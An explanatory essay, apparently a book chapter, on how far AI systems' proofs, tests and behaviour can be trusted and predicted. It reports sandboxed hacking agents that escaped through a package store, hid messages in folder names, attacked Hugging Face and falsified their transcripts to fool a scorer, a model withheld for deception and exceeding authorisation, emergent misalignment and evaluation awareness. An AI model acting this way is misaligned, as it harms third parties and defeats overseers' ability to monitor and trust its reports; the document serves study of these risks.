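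OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 more, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. These 17 cases are a poor guide to the overall error rate, since nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts closely in that time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries about the half or more that Lean hasn't checked. Anyone who relies on those papers before an expert has checked them is betting on the model's record, much as people bet on Deep Blue.

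### What a valid proof leaves open

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's formalised results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge had already found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the written paper in the company's earlier solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem. If so, the model may have produced two different proofs, and the kernel has checked only one of them.

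Experts can sometimes check a statement without fully understanding its proof. When OpenAI claimed a partial solution to the Yang-Mills problem, a question in the mathematics of particle physics, five physicists confirmed that the Lean version matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

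On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* notes that there is no conventional explanation that people can read. Mathematicians therefore have strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet explain why.

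The organisations ran several independent checkers on Alpöge's proof. Two of these have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such a proof can show that a checker follows the rules of its logic, but Löb's theorem prevents the logic from proving its own rules reliable. Checkers can also contain bugs. A Lean release note (2026) describes one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get a false statement past the kernel.

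You can't tell from a valid proof whether the result is new or important, or what the prover left out. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, because successes alone give a poor idea of how often the model succeeds. Even a thousand valid proofs wouldn't make the same model's advice on running a company trustworthy, because no proof checker can check that advice.

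Safety is harder to check than a theorem because nobody knows how to write "this system will not harm people" in a few lines of Lean. Even the robot's narrower proofs apply only to the chemical plant as its axioms describe it. If the axioms assume that a corroded pipe is sound, the robot can correctly prove from them that opening valve 9 is safe, then cause an explosion by opening it.

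## Does behaviour in tests show what a system will do in new conditions?

Without a proof of safety, developers rely mostly on tests. They give an AI system thousands of tasks, watch what it does, and assume it will do much the same for customers. This assumption can fail because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which people observed a system and those in which they use it.

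*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a mathematical answer to how much even the most thorough tests would reveal about a system's behaviour in a new environment.

### What a perfect record leaves open

The assumptions favour the observer. The agent acts as if it had an internal *causal model*, a set of equations for how each thing in its world depends on other things and on hidden factors. It always chooses the action with the highest expected utility under this model. In the training environment, the model gives the correct probabilities for whatever follows each action. The observer has unlimited data on the situations, the actions and how well they turned out, but can't see the model.

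Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a changed environment if an observer can rule out at least one action, because another action is better according to every internal model that fits the record of the agent's earlier behaviour. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous actions.

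In their main example, an agent chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible. B works for all of the 40 per cent of patients who have good blood pressure, and A works for half of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. Doctors then start giving everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. The task is to predict which treatment the agent will now choose.

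The record doesn't show how the 60 per cent of patients without good blood pressure would respond to the treatments once the drug had changed their blood pressure. B has never failed a patient with good blood pressure, but the others may differ from that group in hidden ways, such as fitness, that also affect how well the treatments work. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that both fit the record exactly. In one, B will now help 80 per cent of patients and A only 20 per cent. In the other, A will help 80 per cent and B only 40 per cent. The agent's choice depends on which model it has, and more data from the same hospital wouldn't help the observer find out.

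You can see how far the observer is from ruling out a treatment by considering the worst case for its rival. Suppose that B fails, and A works, for every patient whose blood pressure the drug changed. B then helps only the original 40 per cent. A helps half of those, plus the other 60 per cent, which makes 80 per cent. B's advantage over A is therefore at least

0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

If A fails and B works for all these patients, A helps 20 per cent overall and B helps everyone, so A's lowest possible advantage over B is 0.2 − 1, or −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if its rival's lowest possible advantage were above zero. Both treatments' lowest possible advantages are negative, so the observer can't rule out either.

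The first theorem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* extends this reasoning to any number of actions, for changes that fix part of the environment at a known value. The observer can rule out an action exactly when some alternative would do better even in the alternative's worst case. If no alternative would, there are internal models that fit the record but rank the actions differently.

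What the observer can rule out depends largely on how often the new condition already occurred in the record. If the treatments worked as they do here, but more than two-thirds of the original patients had good blood pressure, the observer could rule out A. It also helps to know that the agent's model is right about several environments. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, even an unlimited record can't rule anything out.

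Bellot and colleagues then relaxed their assumptions. The table shows the results for the medical example, where −1 means that the record is useless.

| What the observer knows | Lowest possible advantage of B | Lowest possible advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model is right about training, and the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
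| The same as the first row, but the agent pursues a substitute goal that is met in at least 90 per cent of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, but 90 per cent of patients end up with the good level | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

An agent that is only roughly rational is also harder to predict. If it ignores differences in utility smaller than some amount λ, the observer can rule out an action only when another action's utility is higher by more than λ. Knowing how the environment works makes prediction easier. For example, the bounds get tighter if the observer knows that a third measured factor accounts for any hidden link between blood pressure and recovery.

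The theorem is about what an observer can *rule out*, a much stricter standard than what is reasonable to expect. It counts every internal model that fits the record, however odd. A doctor who knows something about the disease might find the model that favours B far more plausible and confidently predict B. That confidence would come from the doctor's medical knowledge, not from the agent's record. Forecasters have much less of this kind of background knowledge about large AI models.

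### Bad code and malicious advice

Developers also keep training their systems, and training on one narrow task can change how a system behaves in areas that seem unrelated. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small set of examples). They used 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

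Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and showed that it isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong or absurdly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of the model on these sets and asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malice towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

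The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than absurd advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data.

Fine-tuning a model on data from one field can have a large effect on its answers in others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. The models answered 168 questions from outside those fields eight times each, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of their answers were misaligned.

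Researchers apparently hadn't predicted this. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Wang and colleagues say it was surprising because people would describe the training task as "producing insecure code" but the result as "being generally evil".

Their own explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, including nasty ones. Behaving more like a nasty character makes insecure code more likely, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens the character along with everything else it does. A model that wrote bad code but was otherwise helpful would have fitted the examples too. As with the two medical models, the examples don't settle which of these you get. (The comparison is loose, because a language model may not be maximising anything.)

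Other researchers think the model picks up an intention that the data imply, or that the cause lies in the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as still open and the effect as robust across model families and sizes. That robustness is hard to reconcile with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, in which Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. The training data may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues got less misalignment from insecure code than from bad advice.

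Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment, and that it appeared late, after a model had nearly finished learning its task. Developers can therefore often avoid it by stopping training sooner. With medical data, stopping early prevented the model from becoming more generally untruthful in 67 per cent of cases. Now that researchers know about emergent misalignment, they can look for it and say roughly when to expect it. That doesn't help with the next effect of this kind, which may appear where nobody has thought to test.

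### When the system recognises a test

Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so its readings don't show how fast they drive elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can weaken tests in the same way. The model may have learned that tasks of a certain kind are graded in a certain way, and adjust its behaviour without any plan to deceive.

In Bellot and colleagues' terms, being tested is a condition that holds throughout the record and then stops. If the agent can always tell that it is being tested, the record contains no examples of how it behaves in ordinary use. The worst-case calculation then gives −1 for every pair of actions, as it does for a completely unknown change. Testers can improve on this result by making tests harder to distinguish from real work or by studying samples of real work.

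Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from good results more than the evidence from bad ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model will exceed its instructions in ordinary use. A test catches such a model 90 per cent of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, but only 20 per cent of the time if it does. The test also wrongly fails a well-behaved model 2 per cent of the time. If a model passes without recognising the test, the chance that it will exceed its instructions falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If it passes after recognising the test, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. But if it recognises the test and fails, the chance rises to about 53 per cent.

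### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an AI agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in isolated environments, where they were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

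In fact, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through Artifactory and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

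Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. However, they recognised that they were being tested and believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

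Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, knew about the Hugging Face attack before she saw the evidence, but she was wrong about its scale, methods and motive. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that she assumed a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had launched several helpers. She thought they wanted to steal the answers, and that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled. She hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group, or to make serious efforts to falsify their logs.

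The general kind of behaviour was much less surprising, because OpenAI's systems had been recording it for two months. On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that needed files from the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent used Artifactory to leave a note asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity. In late June, agents gave themselves administrator access. Staff who investigated an alert on 27 June traced it to ExploitGym and found the improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's report as showing that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs.

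OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The figures support part of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to think. The board was a distribution shift, since the models had learned to work together through an official tool. But in May agents had already met impossible tasks and left each other notes, so the combination was less new than "outlier" suggests.

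When OpenAI later reviewed its models' written reasoning, it found that cheating, out-of-bounds probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased during training. Bellot and colleagues' theorem assumes an observer who uses the whole record, but OpenAI's staff were bounded agents with millions of transcripts to read. Much of what they failed to foresee was in records that nobody had searched for it. Someone who knew about the events of May could reasonably have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would try to get out through Artifactory again, but it would have been much harder to predict that they would hide messages in folder names.

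OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Good behaviour in ChatGPT would therefore have been a poor guide to what the same models would do in the company's own laboratory.

### A release that tests stopped

Two months later, on 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because internal tests showed that the model wasn't safe enough. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite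 meet the bar" on either count.

Although worse in some respects, the model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. Persistence had played a similar part in July.

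OpenAI could make this decision by comparing two models on the same tests, without knowing what the new one would do in new conditions. The new model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes the company didn't name. A bad result is also still informative if the model may suspect it is being tested. If it exceeds its authority even then, there is little reason to expect it to be more careful with customers. After July, OpenAI had good reason to test whether its models stayed within their limits.

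The warning was usable but not precise. The reports don't include rates of misbehaviour, and OpenAI had not yet found the cause of the problem. Nobody can check the forecast against ordinary use, because the model was never released to the public.

### Would it help to look inside?

Bellot and colleagues proved their limit for observers who see only an agent's behaviour, and they attribute the uncertainty to a lack of information about its internal mechanisms. Someone who could read the medical agent's equations would know which treatment it will choose. Access to a model's internals could therefore reduce this uncertainty, if people can find and understand the relevant part.

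Developers already have complete access to their own models, but they see only billions of numbers. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down the activity inside a network into separate features, some of which people can interpret. They searched 2.1 million features in GPT-4o for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One responded to text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

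The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed incorrect examples into the training data, the feature became noticeably more active at a share of only 5 per cent, although the model still scored 0 per cent for misalignment on their test questions. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of incorrect examples reached about 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0 per cent on the main test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

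Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that reliably produced it. The fine-tuning was also brief, which made it easy to compare the models before and after. When they used only the training examples, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 whose activity rose most. But somebody would then have had to recognise that it was the one that mattered, and the researchers don't know how well that would work for a problem nobody has seen before.

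Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before the fine-tuning that causes misalignment, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Reading the reasoning that many models write before they act is easier than studying their internals. In the July incident, the agents wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company built that system with the incident in mind, so this result is only weak evidence that it would catch a different problem.

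Even an observer who understood a system's internals perfectly could be unsure what its actions would lead to. The medical agent's model is right about the original hospital, but it may be wrong about what happens when everyone takes the second drug. An observer who had read the model would know which treatment the agent will choose, but not whether the patients will recover. With Deep Blue, observers could predict that it would win without being able to predict its moves.

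## How is the predictability of AI systems measured?

People who use an AI system rarely need to know exactly what it will produce. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants original wording, but would like to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offending anyone and sell the product. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the term *validity indicators* for measurable results of this kind, such as correctness, safety or response time. It proposes that researchers try to predict these instead of the exact outputs, and defines their predictability.

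### A definition that includes the forecaster

A system's *unpredictability* is the lowest average loss that any forecaster within a fixed budget could achieve on a validity indicator. In the simplest case,

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)].

Here i is the task, s is the system and u is the user. V is the validity indicator, and v is its actual value. The forecaster p̂ gives probabilities for V, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, for which lower scores are better. The minimum is over all forecasters within a given budget of data, memory and computing time.

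Predictability is therefore a relation between a system and a bounded forecaster, so it can change even if the system stays the same. A self-driving car may be unpredictable to its passengers but predictable to an engineer with records of a million trips. One forecaster's failure also doesn't show that the system is unpredictable to every forecaster with the same budget, since another might find a pattern that the first one missed. Any one forecaster's loss is thus only an upper limit on Q.

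An unlimited budget could in principle reduce Q to zero, but only if nothing about the system or its results is random. On the version of the Brier score that researchers in this field usually use, which counts only the event itself, even the best forecaster of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time has an average score of 0.21.

A system that always succeeds has a Q of zero, even if its outputs are surprising. For example, someone who knows no mathematics could correctly predict that a flawless theorem prover's next proof will be valid. A system that always fails is just as predictable, so Q is useful only alongside the success rate.

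The validity of an output can also be harder to predict than the output itself. Suppose a spam filter marks every email as genuine. Its outputs are easy to predict, but to predict which ones will be wrong, you would have to recognise spam, which is the filter's intended task.

### Six cars with the same average

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars, each with an average validity of 62.5 per cent on roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. Car A's results depend on the bends and car B's on the fog, so a simple formula with one input predicts each car's results well. Cars C and D need a formula with both inputs. No formula of this type can capture a pattern in the results of cars E and F.

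A passenger who knows only the average success rate can give every trip a 62.5 per cent chance of success. If each trip either succeeds or fails, this forecast has an average Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23, for every car. Looking at a map could bring the score much closer to zero for car A, but would hardly change it for car E.

A system's *validity envelope* is the set of conditions in which people can confidently expect it to work. Formally, it is the largest set of situations in which the average validity is at least a chosen level ω and the forecaster's loss is at most σ. Car A's envelope might include all fairly straight roads. Its owner could let the car drive itself on those roads and take the wheel elsewhere. This makes car A more useful than car E, although both have the same average validity.

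Real systems can have patterns as simple as car A's. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an attempt to predict which competitors would succeed at navigation tasks in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest for AI agents. Always predicting success would have given a Brier score of 0.453, while using each agent's success rate gave 0.176. Adding just three facts about the task (the size of the reward, its distance and its position along one axis) improved the score to 0.154, and using every recorded feature gave 0.148.

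The forecaster in this example didn't need to be able to do the tasks. The copying argument doesn't apply to forecasts of success, because you can know that a task is too hard for an agent without knowing how to do it.

### Can people tell which tasks a model will get right?

People predict how well a model will perform whenever they decide which jobs to give it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies of how accurate these predictions are, and the results are discouraging. In Nicholas Carlini's 2024 forecasting challenge, people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. Vafa and colleagues found that people expected too much of models after interacting with them, especially when the models were large and the stakes were high. These studies used models that are now at least two years old, and people may have become better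 at predicting since then.

One likely reason for these errors is that people judge models as they would judge other people. You can assume that a student who can solve a hard calculus problem can add, but a language model that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easy one in the same subject. Even so, Lexin Zhou and others found in 2024 that people's ratings of a question's difficulty helped predict whether GPT and LLaMA models would get it right. But people made poor use of this information when they had to spot wrong answers.

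A model's explanation of one answer might help people predict its answers to related questions. A direct test would show people the explanation and ask them to make those predictions, which should improve if the explanation describes how the model really reached its answer. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues instead studied whether an explanation helps people judge if the statement it supports is correct. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, the explanations didn't reliably help, even when the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated, which means the explanations didn't convey information that was present in the model.

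### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero

Examples can also teach people how a system chooses. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

The researchers first searched AlphaZero's neural network for *concepts*, which they defined as directions in the network's internal activity that distinguish the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it considered and rejected. They then tested whether examples of a concept could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the same moves as the final version in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

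Each grandmaster received puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to that set, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
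| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). The starting figure is far below the 56.3 per cent agreement that Regan and Haworth found between players rated 2700 and Rybka, probably because Schut and colleagues chose hard positions, in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

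In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero took a seemingly pointless detour, first moving the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreating it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the black king's defences just enough to let White sacrifice its queen a few moves later.

Like Regan and Haworth's figures, these scores measure agreement with a program, not deliberate prediction of it. By the copying argument, though, anyone who could predict the program's choices could also match them.

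The evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts is thin. They improved on eight of the 13, showed no change on three and got worse on two. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no untaught group for comparison. The puzzles in the second set may have been easier. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may also start looking for strange moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely search for such moves, but they describe the experiment only as a proof of concept. The experiment also included no ordinary players, who might not learn from the same examples.

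### Training another model to predict success

An *assessor* is a separate model that predicts whether a system will succeed at a given task. PredictaBoard is a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors. The assessor can't use the model's answer, so it can warn users before they pay to run the model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues used records of how 41 language models did on 11,383 questions from a test called MMLU-Pro. They built 12 simple assessors for each model by combining four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with three standard statistical methods, which gave them 492 pairs of a model and an assessor.

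They measured each assessor's *discrimination*, its ability to tell successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Most assessors did about as well as guessing, and only a few came close to 0.7.

Suppose a law firm can accept errors in no more than 10 per cent of a model's answers. It could use the model only for questions where the assessor's predicted probability of success is above a threshold, and raise that threshold until the error rate among those questions is low enough. The share of questions that remain is a practical measure of the validity envelope. In PredictaBoard, the best pairs kept a good share of the questions when the user could accept 20 per cent errors. That limit isn't very demanding, as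 the best model answered 75 per cent of all the questions correctly. The share fell sharply at 10 per cent, and was close to zero for every assessor at limits stricter than 5 per cent.

The assessors did even worse when predicting results on a second collection of 5,761 questions without further training. But these assessors were simple, meant as a baseline for others to beat, so their losses give only an upper limit on how unpredictable these models are.

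Even an imperfect assessor can be useful. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2022 experiment in which an assessor predicted how well versions of GPT-3 would tidy up data. Users could have avoided 46 per cent of the failures, while losing only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers, by rejecting the tasks that the assessor gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gave their assessors better information than a question's wording. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, covering kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and features such as how unusual a task is. A language model used the rubrics to rate each question's demands from 0 to 5 or more. For instance, a puzzle about somebody's false belief might need level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative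 reasoning.

They then gave 15 language models 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and estimated each model's ability on every scale. Suppose there were only four scales, and a model's abilities on them were 1, 2, 4 and 2. The model would be expected to fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2.

Another scale measures how many things a question requires at once. If a model gets 95 per cent of simple sums right, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting ten sums all right, even though none is harder than the others. A forecaster who ignored the number of sums would underestimate the model's arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues report that assessors using these ratings made better predictions than those using the text alone, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks.

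### Asking the model itself

A model can also estimate its own chance of success. In the GPT-3 experiment, the largest version's estimates had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.125 for the assessor. However, users had to run the model to get its estimate, while the assessor could reject a task before the model ran.

According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, Kadavath and others trained language models in 2022 to predict whether they could answer a question, without considering a particular answer. The models did reasonably well on familiar kinds of task but had difficulty with new ones. Later training can also make self-estimates worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that training GPT-4 on human preferences made its calibration significantly worse.

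Rewarding a model for accurately predicting its own results creates a further problem. The model controls the results as well as the forecasts, so it could earn a perfect score by always predicting failure and then failing. An independent assessor can't do this, because it doesn't do the task.

### Forecasting what a small test didn't show

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test. A developer may try a few thousand requests before releasing a model to customers who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate the risk of such failures before anyone sees one.

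Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a request that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful reply. The researchers call the chance of such a reply the request's *elicitation probability*. For a specific reply, they can calculate it from the model's own word probabilities without waiting for the reply to appear. Let w(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

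−log w(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous requests in the test.

Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of getting a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size. One request in 10,000 would therefore have at least a 10⁻²·⁷ chance, or about one in 460, and one in 100,000 would have at least a 10⁻¹·⁸ chance, or about one in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

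Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, using 100,000 requests per substance. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 per cent were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

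Underestimates are the worst mistakes for safety. This method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, depending on the developer's instructions. Their average error for the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

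Most of the forecasts about dangerous substances concerned one specific harmful sentence, but a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any reply that contained a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 7,725 harmful requests. Estimates from 30 per cent of them reliably approximated the risk from the other 70 per cent. This was an easier test, because the set consisted of 25 versions of each of 309 requests. The researchers divided it at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups.

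All these forecasts assume that customers will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did. Jones and colleagues didn't study distribution shift, and they point out that attackers may change their requests when they see how a model responds.

Their estimate of the total risk also treats replies as independent. If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of request i, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). For 100,000 requests, each with a one in a million chance, this is about 9.5 per cent. The formula wouldn't have worked for the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they exchanged messages. Once one agent had found a way out, others were more likely to use it.

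### Has predictability fallen as capability has risen?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide the newest evidence on the trend in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents on 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and asked the agents to rate their own confidence after finishing. These ratings come too late to help a user decide whether to run the agent, but they can help the user decide which results to check. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review published in September, also uses "predictability" to mean that a system is correct when it is confident.

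Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to users because an agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task may be calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help them find its failures.

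The agents were also inconsistent, often failing tasks they had completed on another attempt, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero wherever possible. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Some models also did much worse when the same instructions were worded differently. However, the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in capability.

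Comparisons like these depend partly on how researchers measure predictability. A forecaster who knows only a model's success rate will get a Brier score of 0.24 if the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and 0.09 if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. More capable models therefore look more predictable on this measure even if nobody gets any better at identifying their failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that this makes the Brier score awkward for comparing models.

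Errors in a test can make agents look less predictable. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents appeared more predictable and, in particular, better calibrated.

On fixed sets of tasks, there is no clear sign that AI systems have become less predictable as they have become more capable. However, Zhou and others found in 2024 that people's predictions became less reliable with more capable models. Results on fixed tasks may also overstate predictability, because people tend to give harder work to better models. On the harder GAIA tasks, agents' confidence was modestly less well calibrated and less useful for telling successes from failures, though this varied considerably between models.

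## How well has the course of AI itself been forecast?

Developers can only test models that exist, but forecasting AI as a whole means predicting models that nobody has built, which may depend on ideas that nobody has had. The philosopher Karl Popper thought a similar difficulty made it impossible to forecast the course of history.

### Predicting an invention

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against Marxists and others who claimed to know where history was heading. Mises Wire, an online economics magazine, gives his argument in three steps:

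1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

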